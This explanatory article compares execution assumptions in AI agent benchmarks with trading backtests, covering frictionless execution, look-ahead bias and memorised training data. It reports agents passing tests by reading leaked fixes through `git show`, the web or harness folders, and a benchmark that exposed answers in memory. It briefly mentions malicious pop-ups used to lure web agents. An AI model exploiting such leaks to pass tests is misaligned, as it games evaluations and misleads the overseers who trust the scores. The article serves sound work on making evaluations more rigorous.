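# Unrealistic execution assumptions in tests of AI agents

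## What agent tests and backtests have in common

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. Software runs the commands the model writes in a terminal, web browser or database, then returns the results so the model can continue. Developers judge agents by giving them sets of tasks and counting how many they complete. Each test relies on assumptions about execution, meaning what happens after the agent chooses an action: whether the action works, how long it takes and what it costs. If these assumptions are more favorable than the conditions in which people will use the agent, the score can overstate how well it will perform. Unrealistic assumptions sometimes make the score too low instead.

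Investors face the same problem in backtests, which replay a trading strategy on past data to estimate how it would have performed. A backtest has to make assumptions about trades that never took place, and finance has a long literature on how those assumptions go wrong. That literature may help with testing agents if the two kinds of test are similar enough in structure.

### The parts of an agent test

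Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, writes the task as a pair, T = (I, s₀), where I is the instruction and s₀ is the starting state of the environment. The environment is the system the agent acts on, such as a codebase or a database. *Messier* also treats the agent as a pair, consisting of a model and a harness (which it calls a scaffold). The model produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions, executes them and returns what the agent may observe. When the trial ends, one or more graders check the outcome. Most graders are programs, though some benchmarks use a second language model or a person.

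An agent's test result depends on the harness as well as the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats every benchmark score as the outcome of a "model-harness pairing", because the same model may behave differently with other tools or a higher retry limit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a small coding task that shows how these parts work together. The task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The instruction is a report that Django, a framework for building websites, accepts usernames that end in a line break. The environment is a copy of Django's code from before the bug was fixed. A model might first request a search. The harness runs it and returns the file that checks usernames, which contains the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`.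 The bug occurs because the final `$` in Python matches both the end of the text and the position just before a closing line break. The model then has the harness replace the `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. The grader applies the change and runs tests that were not shown to the model, and the task counts as solved only if all of them pass. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

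The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt.

### The backtest

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines a backtest as a historical simulation of an algorithmic investment strategy. The simulation computes the profits and losses the strategy would have produced over a past period. One of the paper's examples is a rule that compares two moving averages of a stock's price each day, one over the last m days and the other over the last n days, where m is smaller than n. The rule holds the stock whenever the m-day average is above the n-day average.

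Suppose an account holds $100,000 and the short average rises above the long one on a day when the stock closes at $100. The backtest buys 350 shares. Some weeks later the averages cross back, and the backtest sells at a close of $101 and records a profit of $350. The return (the change in the account's value divided by its starting value) is 0.35%.

A real buyer would have paid a little more. In its entry *Bid price*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's glossary for investors defines the bid as the highest price that a buyer will pay and the ask as the lowest at which a seller will sell; the difference is the spread. Traders state such small amounts in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, simulates accounts of $100,000 and charges half the spread on each side of a trade. At a spread of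 20 basis points, a buyer therefore pays the closing price times 1.001 and a seller receives the closing price times 0.999. A commission of one basis point comes on top. (Xue's formula also has a term for price impact, the movement that an order itself causes, which is negligible for 350 shares.) Applied to the trade above, with the sale always at a close of $101, these charges and a possible delay give the following results:

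| How the simulator fills the order | Price paid | Price received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the close, without costs | $100.00 | $101.00 | $350 |
| At the close, with spread and commission | $100.10 | $100.90 | $273 |
| Same costs, purchase a day late, stock now at $100.40 | $100.50 | $100.90 | $132 |
| Same costs, purchase a day late, stock now at $99.50 | $99.60 | $100.90 | $448 |

The rule made the same decision in every row. Spread and commission can only reduce returns, whereas a delay can raise or lower them. In Xue's experiment, a trading policy that took its signals from the language model deepseek-v4-pro returned 5.0% on average when orders filled at once and in full, and 7.6% when the simulator added a delay and other frictions. Frequent trading was expensive in the experiment and the frictions suppressed some of it, so Xue does not interpret the higher return as better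 judgment.

Profit alone ignores how much the account swung on the way. The Sharpe ratio, which the CFA Institute's *Sharpe ratio and the information ratio* describes as the industry standard for measuring risk-adjusted return, divides the average return above a risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. Bailey and colleagues give the annual version as

SR = (μ / σ) × √q,

where μ is the mean return in excess of a risk-free asset such as a government note, σ is the standard deviation of those excess returns and q is the number of returns per year. A strategy with a mean daily excess return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or 0.79, since a year has about 252 trading days. One basis point of cost per day lowers the mean to 0.04% and the ratio to 0.63. Delays can alter σ as well, because they change which days' price movements the account is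 exposed to.

### The execution convention

Xue points out that a backtester has to determine when and how a trading agent's proposed trade fills before the proposal can be scored. The harness and environment of a coding test do the same for a coding agent's actions. Both kinds of test place a decision-maker in a recorded or simulated world, and both need a rule that produces a new state from the current state and the chosen action. This rule, the execution convention, determines when, how completely and at what cost the action takes effect.

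The convention for how actions take effect is easy to overlook because it is often not part of the task itself. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components of a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line: an instruction, a software container in which to work, a test suite and a reference solution. None of these determines whether the agent must wait for a command to finish. In the interface that *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) built for the benchmark, the agent can type without waiting, but has to read the screen later to learn what happened. The paper notes that a command with a short waiting limit would also have been possible, but "would define another environment version". Studies of trading agents often leave the convention unstated. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80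 studies in which such agents acted in a simulated or real market, and only 47 reported how orders took effect.

### Three assumptions

*Frictionless execution* is the assumption that every action takes effect as intended, immediately and in full. MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated system of patient records, is an extreme case. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines its code and finds that when an agent writes to a record, the software checks the format of the request, replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully", and changes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper documents this shortcut, but the agent is not told about it. A real system might reject the entry or save only part of it, and an agent that never checks would then leave a patient's record wrong. Tests on websites make a milder version of the assumption, that pages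 load promptly, servers do not return errors, and buttons work as soon as they appear. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) calls this "failure-free infrastructure".

*Perfect information timing* is the assumption that the agent sees only what it could have known at decision time, when it commits to an action. SWE-bench tasks place an agent in a past state of a codebase, but the model may have read about later changes during training. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 using such knowledge on a Django task whose hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the instruction did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and decided to implement it. In finance, the error of using later information is called look-ahead bias, and it is hard to spot from the output. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for financial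 agents, classes it as a silent failure because the finished report looks as persuasive as one based on a sound backtest.

*Costless actions* is the assumption that actions, delays and failed attempts use up nothing of value. Anthropic sketches a coding test in which the agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. The graders examine the code, the security log and the tools the agent used. The test records the number of turns, the amount of text and the response times separately, and these don't affect the grade. An agent that takes two minutes can therefore get the same grade as one that takes an hour and makes forty wrong edits.

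Resetting the environment also hides the consequences of an agent's mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sensibly advises test designers to clear all leftover data before each new task, so that one task does not influence the next. But this means the agent never has to deal with problems it caused in earlier tasks. Some benchmarks do penalize damage within a task. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which has agents work on a construction company's accounts, checks that the expected changes were made and that no forbidden ones were. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reduces the whole score to zero if an agent tampers with protected resources or discloses sensitive data.

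### Faults of a different kind

A score can mislead for reasons unrelated to execution. Zhu and colleagues require that a positive result on a benchmark indicate success at the task, and that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the capability being tested. A wrong answer key or a faulty grader violates the first requirement. For example, the tests for one SWE-bench Verified task, about diagrams generated by the Python tool pylint, import a function named `get_annotation`. The instruction never mentions that name, so a correct solution that doesn't use it fails. Such faults are common. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

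Cheating is a separate problem. KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics processors, once left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them without computing them.

Execution assumptions affect the outcome before grading, so an honest agent can benefit from them even when the grader and answer key are flawless. In practice, execution and grading faults overlap. MedAgentBench's grader counts the false success message as evidence that the write was correct, and the `edit_only` tests were themselves unfair because they enforced a requirement missing from the instruction.

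### Ceiling scores and operating scores

A test without friction can still be useful because it gives a ceiling score, an estimate of the best an agent could do. An operating score measures performance under the delays, limits and costs of a stated use. The $350 in the table is a reasonable ceiling score for the moving-average rule, but spread and commission would have reduced the account's earnings by $77, to $273.

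A score is therefore inflated only relative to a claim that somebody makes with it. For example, an agent that solves a task in 75% of independent trials has a chance of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, of succeeding at least once in three trials, and a chance of 0.75³, about 42%, of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends choosing between these measures according to the product. The 98% figure is appropriate for a programmer who can run three attempts and keep whichever works, but it would be badly inflated for a customer-service agent that has to get every case right. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply a related principle to the tools inside a test, that a simplification is benign exactly when it is disclosed to the agent in the interface.

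A test without friction can still underestimate the best an agent can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, warns that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, and that bugs in a test can make an agent look weaker than it is. If an agent fails because of a broken tool, its score does not measure its best possible performance, or its performance in actual use unless the tool is equally broken there.

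### Where the comparison with finance is weak

Most agent tasks end in a pass or a fail, whereas a trade ends in an amount of money. Krsteski and colleagues could reduce the result of a trial to 0 or 1 on all 30 of the benchmarks they collected. A cost of ten basis points always takes ten basis points from a trade, but friction in a task may not change the result until it turns a pass into a fail. The Sharpe ratio also adds little for pass-or-fail tasks, because it ranks agents exactly as the pass rate does. If an agent passes with probability p, its results have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the ratio of the two, √(p / (1 − p)), rises whenever p rises. *Harness-Bench* is closer to a trading account because it gives weighted credit for parts of a task. For example, an agent that cleans a set of sales data correctly but botches the report on it scores 0.79.

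A backtest can subtract the bid-ask spread from the profit because both are in dollars. In an agent test, no market sets a rate for converting ten minutes of waiting or a wrongly deleted file into a fraction of a solved task, so a tester who wants to include these in the score has to choose a rate and defend it.

Finally, an agent's task usually has no opponent. In a market, other traders react to a large order and the price moves against the buyer, but a bug in Django does not get harder to fix when an agent starts reading the code. Exceptions include the malicious pop-up windows that Kara and colleagues inserted into web pages to lure agents to a hostile site. Agent tests also have the advantage that the agent's actions change the test environment. When an agent edits a codebase in a container, its next step has to deal with the result, whereas the recorded prices in a backtest stay the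 same whatever the strategy does.

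## Information the agent should not yet have

Perfect information timing has an exact definition. Let Iₜ be everything that an agent could have obtained by time t, when it commits to an action. The action aₜ must follow from that information alone:

aₜ = π(Iₜ),

where π is the agent's decision rule. Look-ahead bias is the amount by which a score rises because the rule also received something from outside Iₜ. The definition implies a practical check: if a tester alters only records from after time t and runs the test again, aₜ should stay the same, apart from any randomness in the agent itself.

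The relevant time is when the information became available, which can be later than the date attached to it. Companies usually publish their accounts for the quarter ending on 31 March weeks later. A backtest that uses those accounts to buy shares on 1 April gives the agent information it should not yet have, even though the figures cover only March and earlier.

Researchers who train trading models usually guard against look-ahead bias by fitting the model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. This keeps the test years out of training, but it does not control what the model receives on each day of the test. For example, one input might be a seven-day average of a stock's trading volume, centered on the current day. In a test on 2016, the input for 8 March would then include the volumes of 9, 10 and 11 March, which would not have been available that day.

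### Breaking one rule at a time

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how much errors of this kind add to a backtest's results. ("Alpha" is investors' word for returns beyond what the overall market explains.) They started with a reference backtest without these errors, in which a model scores every stock after the market closes on day t, using prices and volumes up to that close. The backtest buys the top-scoring tenth in equal amounts at the next day's opening price. The model learns to forecast returns starting from that same open.

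They then broke the reference's rules one at a time, in five ways. Three of these affect what the model receives:

- Rolling statistics, such as averages over recent days, reach three days into the future.
- The inputs are on a scale that depends on the whole sample, including the test years, instead of the training years alone.
- The measure of which stocks move together uses returns from about six months on either side of the date, instead of past returns only.

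The other two affect the trade. In one, the backtest buys at the close of day t, although the model needs that closing price to compute its scores. In the other, it buys at the open of day t, although the model's inputs include that day's high, low, close and volume, which are not yet known at that point.

For each broken rule v, they calculated a Leakage Gain:

LG(v) = q(v; m, a, h, c) − q(clean; m, a, h, c).

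Here q is a performance measure such as the Sharpe ratio, m is the market, a is the kind of model, h is the number of days over which it forecasts, and c is the trading cost. This is a paired switch test, in which a tester runs the same test twice and changes only one assumption. The two terms differ only in the rule, so the difference between them measures the effect of breaking it. Comparing two published backtests would not isolate this effect, because they usually also differ in their stocks, years and models.

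The experiment tested six kinds of model on 439 US stocks from the S&P 500 and 186 Chinese stocks from the CSI 300, with forecasts over 5 and 20 trading days. Each year from 2016 to 2024 served as a test year for models trained on earlier data. The simplest model, momentum, has no training and ranks stocks by their return over the past 20 days. The others were ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), a set of decision trees (LightGBM), a neural network that also uses data on related stocks, and two neural networks for sequences (an LSTM and a transformer).

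The table gives the change in the Sharpe ratio for three of the models on US stocks at the five-day horizon, after a trading cost of five basis points. The clean Sharpe ratio is in brackets.

| Broken rule | Ridge (0.68) | Momentum (0.49) | Transformer (−0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase at the same day's open | +21.65 | +5.41 | +6.09 |
| Rolling statistics reach three days ahead | +19.43 | 0.00 | +9.19 |
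| Purchase at the same day's close | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.41 |
| Scale of inputs depends on the whole sample | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Links between stocks use future returns | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.26 |

Buying at the same day's open raises the ridge model's Sharpe ratio from 0.68 to 22.33, which implies a mean daily return of 22.33 / √252, or 1.4 standard deviations. If returns were normally distributed, the account would lose money on only about 8% of days. No real strategy of this kind performs so well. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose impossible rules to find out which errors matter, and they do not suggest that published backtests are inflated by this much.

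Future information does not help much if it has little to do with which stocks will rise. Knowing that two stocks will move together over the next six months does not reveal whether they will rise or fall. Rescaling an input changes it in the same way for every stock, so the stocks keep the same order on that input.

### Why the open leaks and the close barely does

A hypothetical stock opens at $100.00 on Monday and closes at $103.00. It opens at $103.20 on Tuesday and closes at $102.90, then opens at $103.00 on Wednesday. On Monday evening, a model gives the stock a high score because it rose that day.

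In the clean reference, the backtest buys at Tuesday's open and measures the one-day return to Wednesday's open, which is −0.19%. If it buys at Monday's open instead, the one-day return runs from $100.00 to $103.20, a gain of 3.20%. Most of that gain was already in the model's inputs. With O for opening prices and C for closing prices, the return splits into two factors:

O(Tue) / O(Mon) = [C(Mon) / O(Mon)] × [O(Tue) / C(Mon)]

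1.0320 = 1.0300 × 1.0019.

The first factor is Monday's rise, which is fully included in the model's input, so the model can make money just by picking stocks that have already gone up. Momentum gains less from this error than ridge regression does, probably because its 20-day return mixes the current day with 19 others. Ridge regression trains on returns with the same flaw, so it can learn to give the current day more weight.

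If the backtest buys at Monday's close, the return runs from $103.00 to $102.90, a loss of 0.10%. This trade is not strictly possible either, because the model computes its score from the closing price, and the market has shut by the time the score is ready. But the return includes only price changes after the model's latest data, so none of the profit is known in advance. The only error is that the purchase happens one night too early, at a slightly different price. That could matter more for a strategy that relies on reacting to news within minutes.

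Across the four more complex kinds of model, same-day-close trading added an average of only 0.07 to the Sharpe ratio on US stocks and 0.06 on Chinese ones, but individual results varied more. On Chinese stocks, it added 0.48 to LightGBM's clean ratio of 0.93 at the five-day horizon and subtracted 0.31 from the transformer's ratio of 0.58 at the 20-day horizon. The error can therefore distort a comparison between two particular models even though its average effect is small.

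### Checking where the gain comes from

A paired difference shows that a rule matters, but not that future information is the reason. Moving a purchase to the morning changes both the price and the trade's relation to the inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two more checks, using ridge regression on 2024 data.

The perturbation check altered the records from after the decision, but not the earlier history or the returns used for scoring. The clean model's scores did not change, as expected of a model without look-ahead bias. The scores of the model with three extra days in its rolling statistics changed substantially, by 3.06 on a normalized scale for US stocks and 2.41 for Chinese stocks.

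The masking check replaced each day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. The clean model lost some legitimate information, but its result changed only mildly. The Sharpe ratio of the version that buys at the same day's open fell by 35.35 on US stocks and 20.43 on Chinese stocks. The US fall is larger than the gain of 21.65 in the table because it comes from a single year and a simpler set of inputs. If the gain had come from the morning price, masking would have left most of it in place.

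For ridge regression, buying at the same day's open increased the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years, in both markets and at both horizons. The reported p-value of 0.002 is the lowest that the one-sided test can produce with nine years of data, because the chance of nine increases in a row is 1/2⁹, or about 0.002, if increases and decreases are equally likely. Higher trading costs did not remove the effect. At 50 basis points, the Sharpe ratio on US stocks was −2.43 without the leak and 14.73 with it.

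The clean reference may contain some look-ahead bias because Zhang and colleagues did not fully reconstruct which companies belonged to each index on each past date. A list of stocks drawn up later tends to favor companies that survived and grew, which can make every strategy look better. Both sides of each comparison share this flaw, so it should affect the Leakage Gains much less than the clean ratios. The experiment also tested only one broken rule at a time, and the combined effect of two errors may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

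### Fixes left in a repository's history

When a coding test uses a bug that the developers have since fixed, the decision time is just before the fix, so Iₜ, the information available at that time, does not include the fix.

The software that stores these codebases can expose this information. Git, which most such projects use, saves each set of changes as a commit. Checking out an old commit restores the files to their earlier state but leaves later commits in the repository, where an agent can list them with `git log` and display them with `git show`.

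Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, found this flaw in the public containers for the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. In another paired switch test, they ran 13 models on the public containers and on cleaned copies with the same files and earlier history but without the later commits. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the share of tasks that a model solved in the public containers after using `git show` on the commit with the fix.

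| Model | Cleaned containers | Public containers | Change after cleaning, in points | Solved after opening the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.58% | 57.45% | −6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.01% | 53.67% | −3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.58% | 59.90% | −3.32 | 5.33% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.45% | 58.57% | −1.12 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.50% | 54.00% | +0.50 | 0.21% |

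Apart from the top three in the table, no model's score changed by more than 1.12 points. The public scores have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so changes of that size could be due to chance.

The leak helped only some models, so it also changed their ranking. Opus 4.6 ranked third of the 13 in the public containers but eighth in the cleaned ones, where it fell behind its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.0 and Claude Fable 5 score about 79% in the public containers. Gupta and colleagues do not report their scores in the cleaned containers, so it is unclear how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better coding.

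The last column is a lower bound on how often agents saw the answer. It leaves out agents that found the fix through `git log -p`, which prints the changes in many commits at once, or by comparing the current files with a later branch. It also leaves out agents that saw the same edit in a later commit, or read a commit message that describes the fix without showing it.

The change in the score is a better measure of how much the leak inflated it than the column of direct views. GPT-5.4 opened the fix and solved the task in 5.33% of cases, but its score fell by only 3.32 points when the later history was removed. It could presumably have solved some of those tasks without help, so the column is not a lower bound on the inflation. The column is still useful as evidence that the leak caused the inflation.

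### Telling agents to look

Gupta and colleagues also tested four of Alibaba's Qwen models under a third condition. They kept the public containers and added an instruction to inspect every file's history before editing it and to search all branches for each symbol named in the task.

| Model | Cleaned containers | Public containers | Public, told to inspect history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.39% | 57.75% | 64.51% |
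| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.68% | 51.40% | 66.81% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.68% | 47.44% | 55.51% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.22% | 46.70% | 48.91% |

Qwen3-Coder Next gained 14.36 points from the later history without any prompting, about twice as much as Opus 4.6. Its cleaned score is close to its developer's published 44.3%. Qwen3.6 27B gained little without the instruction, but with it scored 17.13 points above its cleaned result. A leak that has little effect with one prompt can therefore have a large effect with another, so a tester cannot dismiss it just because current agents rarely use it.

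The first and last columns differ in both the containers and the instruction. Older commits are legitimate information, and reading them may help an agent understand the code, which could account for some of the 17.13 points. Running the same instruction in the cleaned containers would separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include this.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak in SWE-bench-Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The software that built its containers removed later history only from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local copy of the history intact. Task descriptions sometimes contained the number of the request that introduced the fix, so an agent could search for the fix directly.

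They ran eight models in the OpenClaw harness both before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model ran only once per condition, so a loss as small as Qwen 3.6-flash's six tasks could be due to chance. But if chance alone explained the results, some of the eight scores should have risen.

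### History that an agent may use

A repository's older commits can also reveal a fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a case involving bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report described the problem as a return of an older one, issue 56. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the history for that number and found a commit with the same change that the developers later used to fix the new bug. It followed that commit almost line for line and passed.

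Le and colleagues treat this as a leak, though they acknowledge that a human developer would have done the same. By the definition above, whether it is one depends on when the commit was made. If the commit predates the bug report, as the reference to an older issue suggests, the agent used only information from Iₜ and there was no look-ahead bias. Separately, the test may still be a poor measure of whether an agent can devise a fix from scratch.

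In their standard setup, Le and colleagues delete a repository's entire history and leave a single commit with the buggy code. This reliably removes the fix, but it also removes records that a real developer would have, so the test could underestimate an agent's performance in ordinary maintenance work. Gupta and colleagues removed only the later commits, which takes out the fix and keeps the earlier records.

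A fix can also reach the agent through the harness's own files. In an earlier version of their harness, Le and colleagues kept the build instructions in the same folder as the developers' fix and told the agent to consult the folder when necessary. On a bug in the programming language PHP, the agent listed the folder's contents, found the path to the fix and produced an identical change. They now give the agent a separate folder with only the files it is allowed to see.

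### Searching the web as of a past date

Cleaning the repository does not help if the agent can look up the fix online. Le and colleagues gave Claude Code a bug in xz, a compression library for the language Go, and left the agent's web tools on, which is the default setting. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, and the fourth fetched the developers' fix. The agent copied the approach, cited the page and passed every test. Testers have to cut the container off from the network, because an agent with a command line can download pages with a program such as `curl` even when its search tool is off.

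Some tests require search. For example, a tester may measure how well an agent forecasts events by asking about past ones, whose outcomes are already known. The agent needs news from before each event. The tester can limit the agent's search to pages dated before the decision time, but this date filter can fail in two ways.

A web page may have changed since its stated date. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 1 March about an upcoming court ruling and adds the outcome at the top on 20 March. If the page still carries its original date, a search limited to the first week of March returns an article that contains the outcome. The same problem arises when data services replace an old figure with a corrected one, because a backtest then uses the corrected figure for a day when investors had only the original.

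Search rankings can leak information even if no page has changed. A search engine ranks pages partly by how many other pages link to them and how often people click on them, and many of those links and clicks come after the event. If ten small companies were seeking a buyer in March and one of them found one in April, articles about that company would have attracted more links and readers since then. An agent that searches in December for "takeover candidates", with a filter for March, may find an unchanged March article about that company at the top of the results because of what happened in April.

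A frozen archive solves both problems if it holds the pages as they were at decision time and ranks them using only the links and text in the archive. It also allows a paired switch test, in which the same agent answers the same questions once with the archive and once with date-filtered live search, and the tester compares the scores. The difference would include any effect of the archive's smaller size or weaker search engine. The tester could estimate that effect with questions about events that are still undecided, since neither source contains the answers.

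### Backtests that agents build themselves

In the tests described so far, the tester built the environment and had to keep future data out of it. *FINCOSMOS* leaves this to the agent. A language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind but starts with a vague request and reveals details only when asked. The agent has to find data on the web, write a backtest and deliver the results. The investor tells the agent the last date from which it may use data, but nothing prevents the agent from downloading later data.

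Programs then inspect what the agent delivered. The session fails if any row of data is dated after the cutoff. Every trade must fill on a later date than the signal that prompted it, and any company accounts behind a purchase must have been public by then. The rule on trades is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' results require, because it also excludes purchases at the same day's close. But it is easy to check from a list of dates, and it catches the far more serious error of buying at the same day's open.

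The programs also recalculate the returns from the agent's record of its trades. A reported return may differ from the recalculated one by at most 0.02, and a Sharpe ratio by at most 0.5. This helps to detect look-ahead bias because, without a record of the trades, no one can tell when they took place.

The benchmark's creators tested four agents, each in 30 sessions. The table shows how many sessions passed the two checks on timing.

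| Agent and model | All data within the cutoff | Trades follow their signals |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 21 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 9 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 9 | 10 |

An agent can fail the checks in this table without using future data. It also fails if it delivers nothing to check, and 70% of the agents' turns hit a 300-second limit. Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools failed both checks in all 30 of its sessions, although it had no way to get future data.

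The 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor are more informative because they ended with a finished report. In 15 of them, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or filled trades before their signals. All 35 failed at least one of the benchmark's checks, most often because the agent had not supplied the trades or prices needed to recalculate its returns. A language model that graded the conversations and reports, without the programs' checks, would have accepted 17 of the 35. It agreed closely with human experts on the questions it was asked to judge, but the errors were not visible in the material it read.

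Checking dates does not catch every leak of later information. A row dated June 2023 passes even if the data provider revised its value in 2025. An agent can also use only data from before each cutoff and still choose a strategy based on which stocks did well, because its model learned this in training.

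## What the model remembers from training

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's shares went up or down on 29 July. They gave it the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, but no news. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

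This is probably because its training text included reports of what happened. If this model is given the loan announcement in a backtest and asked for a forecast, it can answer from memory, even if the test environment contains nothing dated after 28 July.

An ordinary trading rule contains no record of what a particular stock did on a particular day. The moving-average rule, for example, consists of two numbers, m and n, though its designer may have chosen them with hindsight.

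In the notation aₜ = π(Iₜ), the future information is in the decision rule π instead of the input Iₜ. Training fits π to text up to a cutoff date T, so π may already contain the outcome if the decision time t is earlier than T. Changing the environment's later records and rerunning the test would not reveal this, because the agent never needed those records.

### Results before and after the cutoff

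A tester can look for memorized outcomes by running the same agent on periods before and after its training cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) did this with AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program in which language-model agents act as analysts, a risk manager and a portfolio manager. Once a month, the agents divided an account among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla.

The first period ran from April to September 2021, before the cutoffs of the three standard models in the test. The second ran from July to December 2024, after the cutoffs of the two Llama models and starting in the month of DeepSeek 3.2's cutoff. Buying equal amounts of the five stocks and holding them returned 25.3% in the first period and 24.8% in the second. Benhenda defines alpha as the agent's return minus this buy-and-hold return, and alpha decay as the change in alpha between the periods. The test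 also included Pitinf, a family of commercial models with a cutoff of January 2020, so both periods came after it.

| Strategy | Alpha in 2021, in points | Alpha in 2024, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
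| Buying recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Random weights | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

Memorization would explain the standard models' losses, but two strategies without any memory also lost more than ten points. The market evidently changed in ways that don't show up in the similar buy-and-hold returns. Pitinf's stable results are better evidence of memorization because these models traded through the same change, although they may differ from the standard models in more than their cutoff. The experiment covered only five stocks and two half-years, which is too little data to determine how much of the decline came from memory. Benhenda recommends at least 20 stocks and four periods.

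A change in the market can also hide memorization. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. From 2012 to 2023, before the model's cutoff, a label one step better went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher on the next trading day. In 2024, after the cutoff, the difference was 0.44 points. A more direct test, described below, found signs that memory gave the model an advantage, although a simple comparison of the two periods would suggest that it didn't.

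Averages over many events can hide memorization too. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared models' forecasts with the outcomes of prediction markets, where people bet on events. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.196 on events before its training cutoff and 0.186 on events after it, and no Claude model's score changed by more than 0.03. But the Claude models predicted heavily traded events at least as accurately as obscure ones before the cutoff, and less accurately after it. They would show this pattern if they remembered the outcomes of well-publicized events.

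### Hiding names and dates

An agent that cannot tell which company or day it is looking at should not be able to recall what happened. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built a trading benchmark that replaces the names of Chinese stocks with aliases and calendar dates with day numbers, including in the agent's tool results. They tested the disguise by asking ten models to identify the stock and date behind 200 disguised samples. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases, and no model got both the stock and the date (within seven trading days) in more than 1.5%.

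They then tested the model Step-3.5-Flash with and without the disguise. When it had no prices, it made trades if given real stock names but kept all its money in cash if given aliases. When it could look up prices and other indicators, real names led it to justify purchases with phrases such as "defensive blue-chip", whereas with aliases it compared the stocks' figures. Memory affected the model's stated reasons much more than its median return, which was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with aliases.

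In other tasks, hiding names does lower performance, but sometimes because it removes legitimate knowledge about the company rather than memorized outcomes. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs, which is a bad sign for a struggling retailer but may be a good one for a profitable technology company that is cutting costs. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk of a credit-rating downgrade. The transcripts and the later ratings were from after the model's cutoff, so it could not have memorized the outcomes, but its estimates were still more accurate with the original transcripts than with disguised ones. On transcripts from before the cutoff, the researchers found little evidence that memory improved the estimates.

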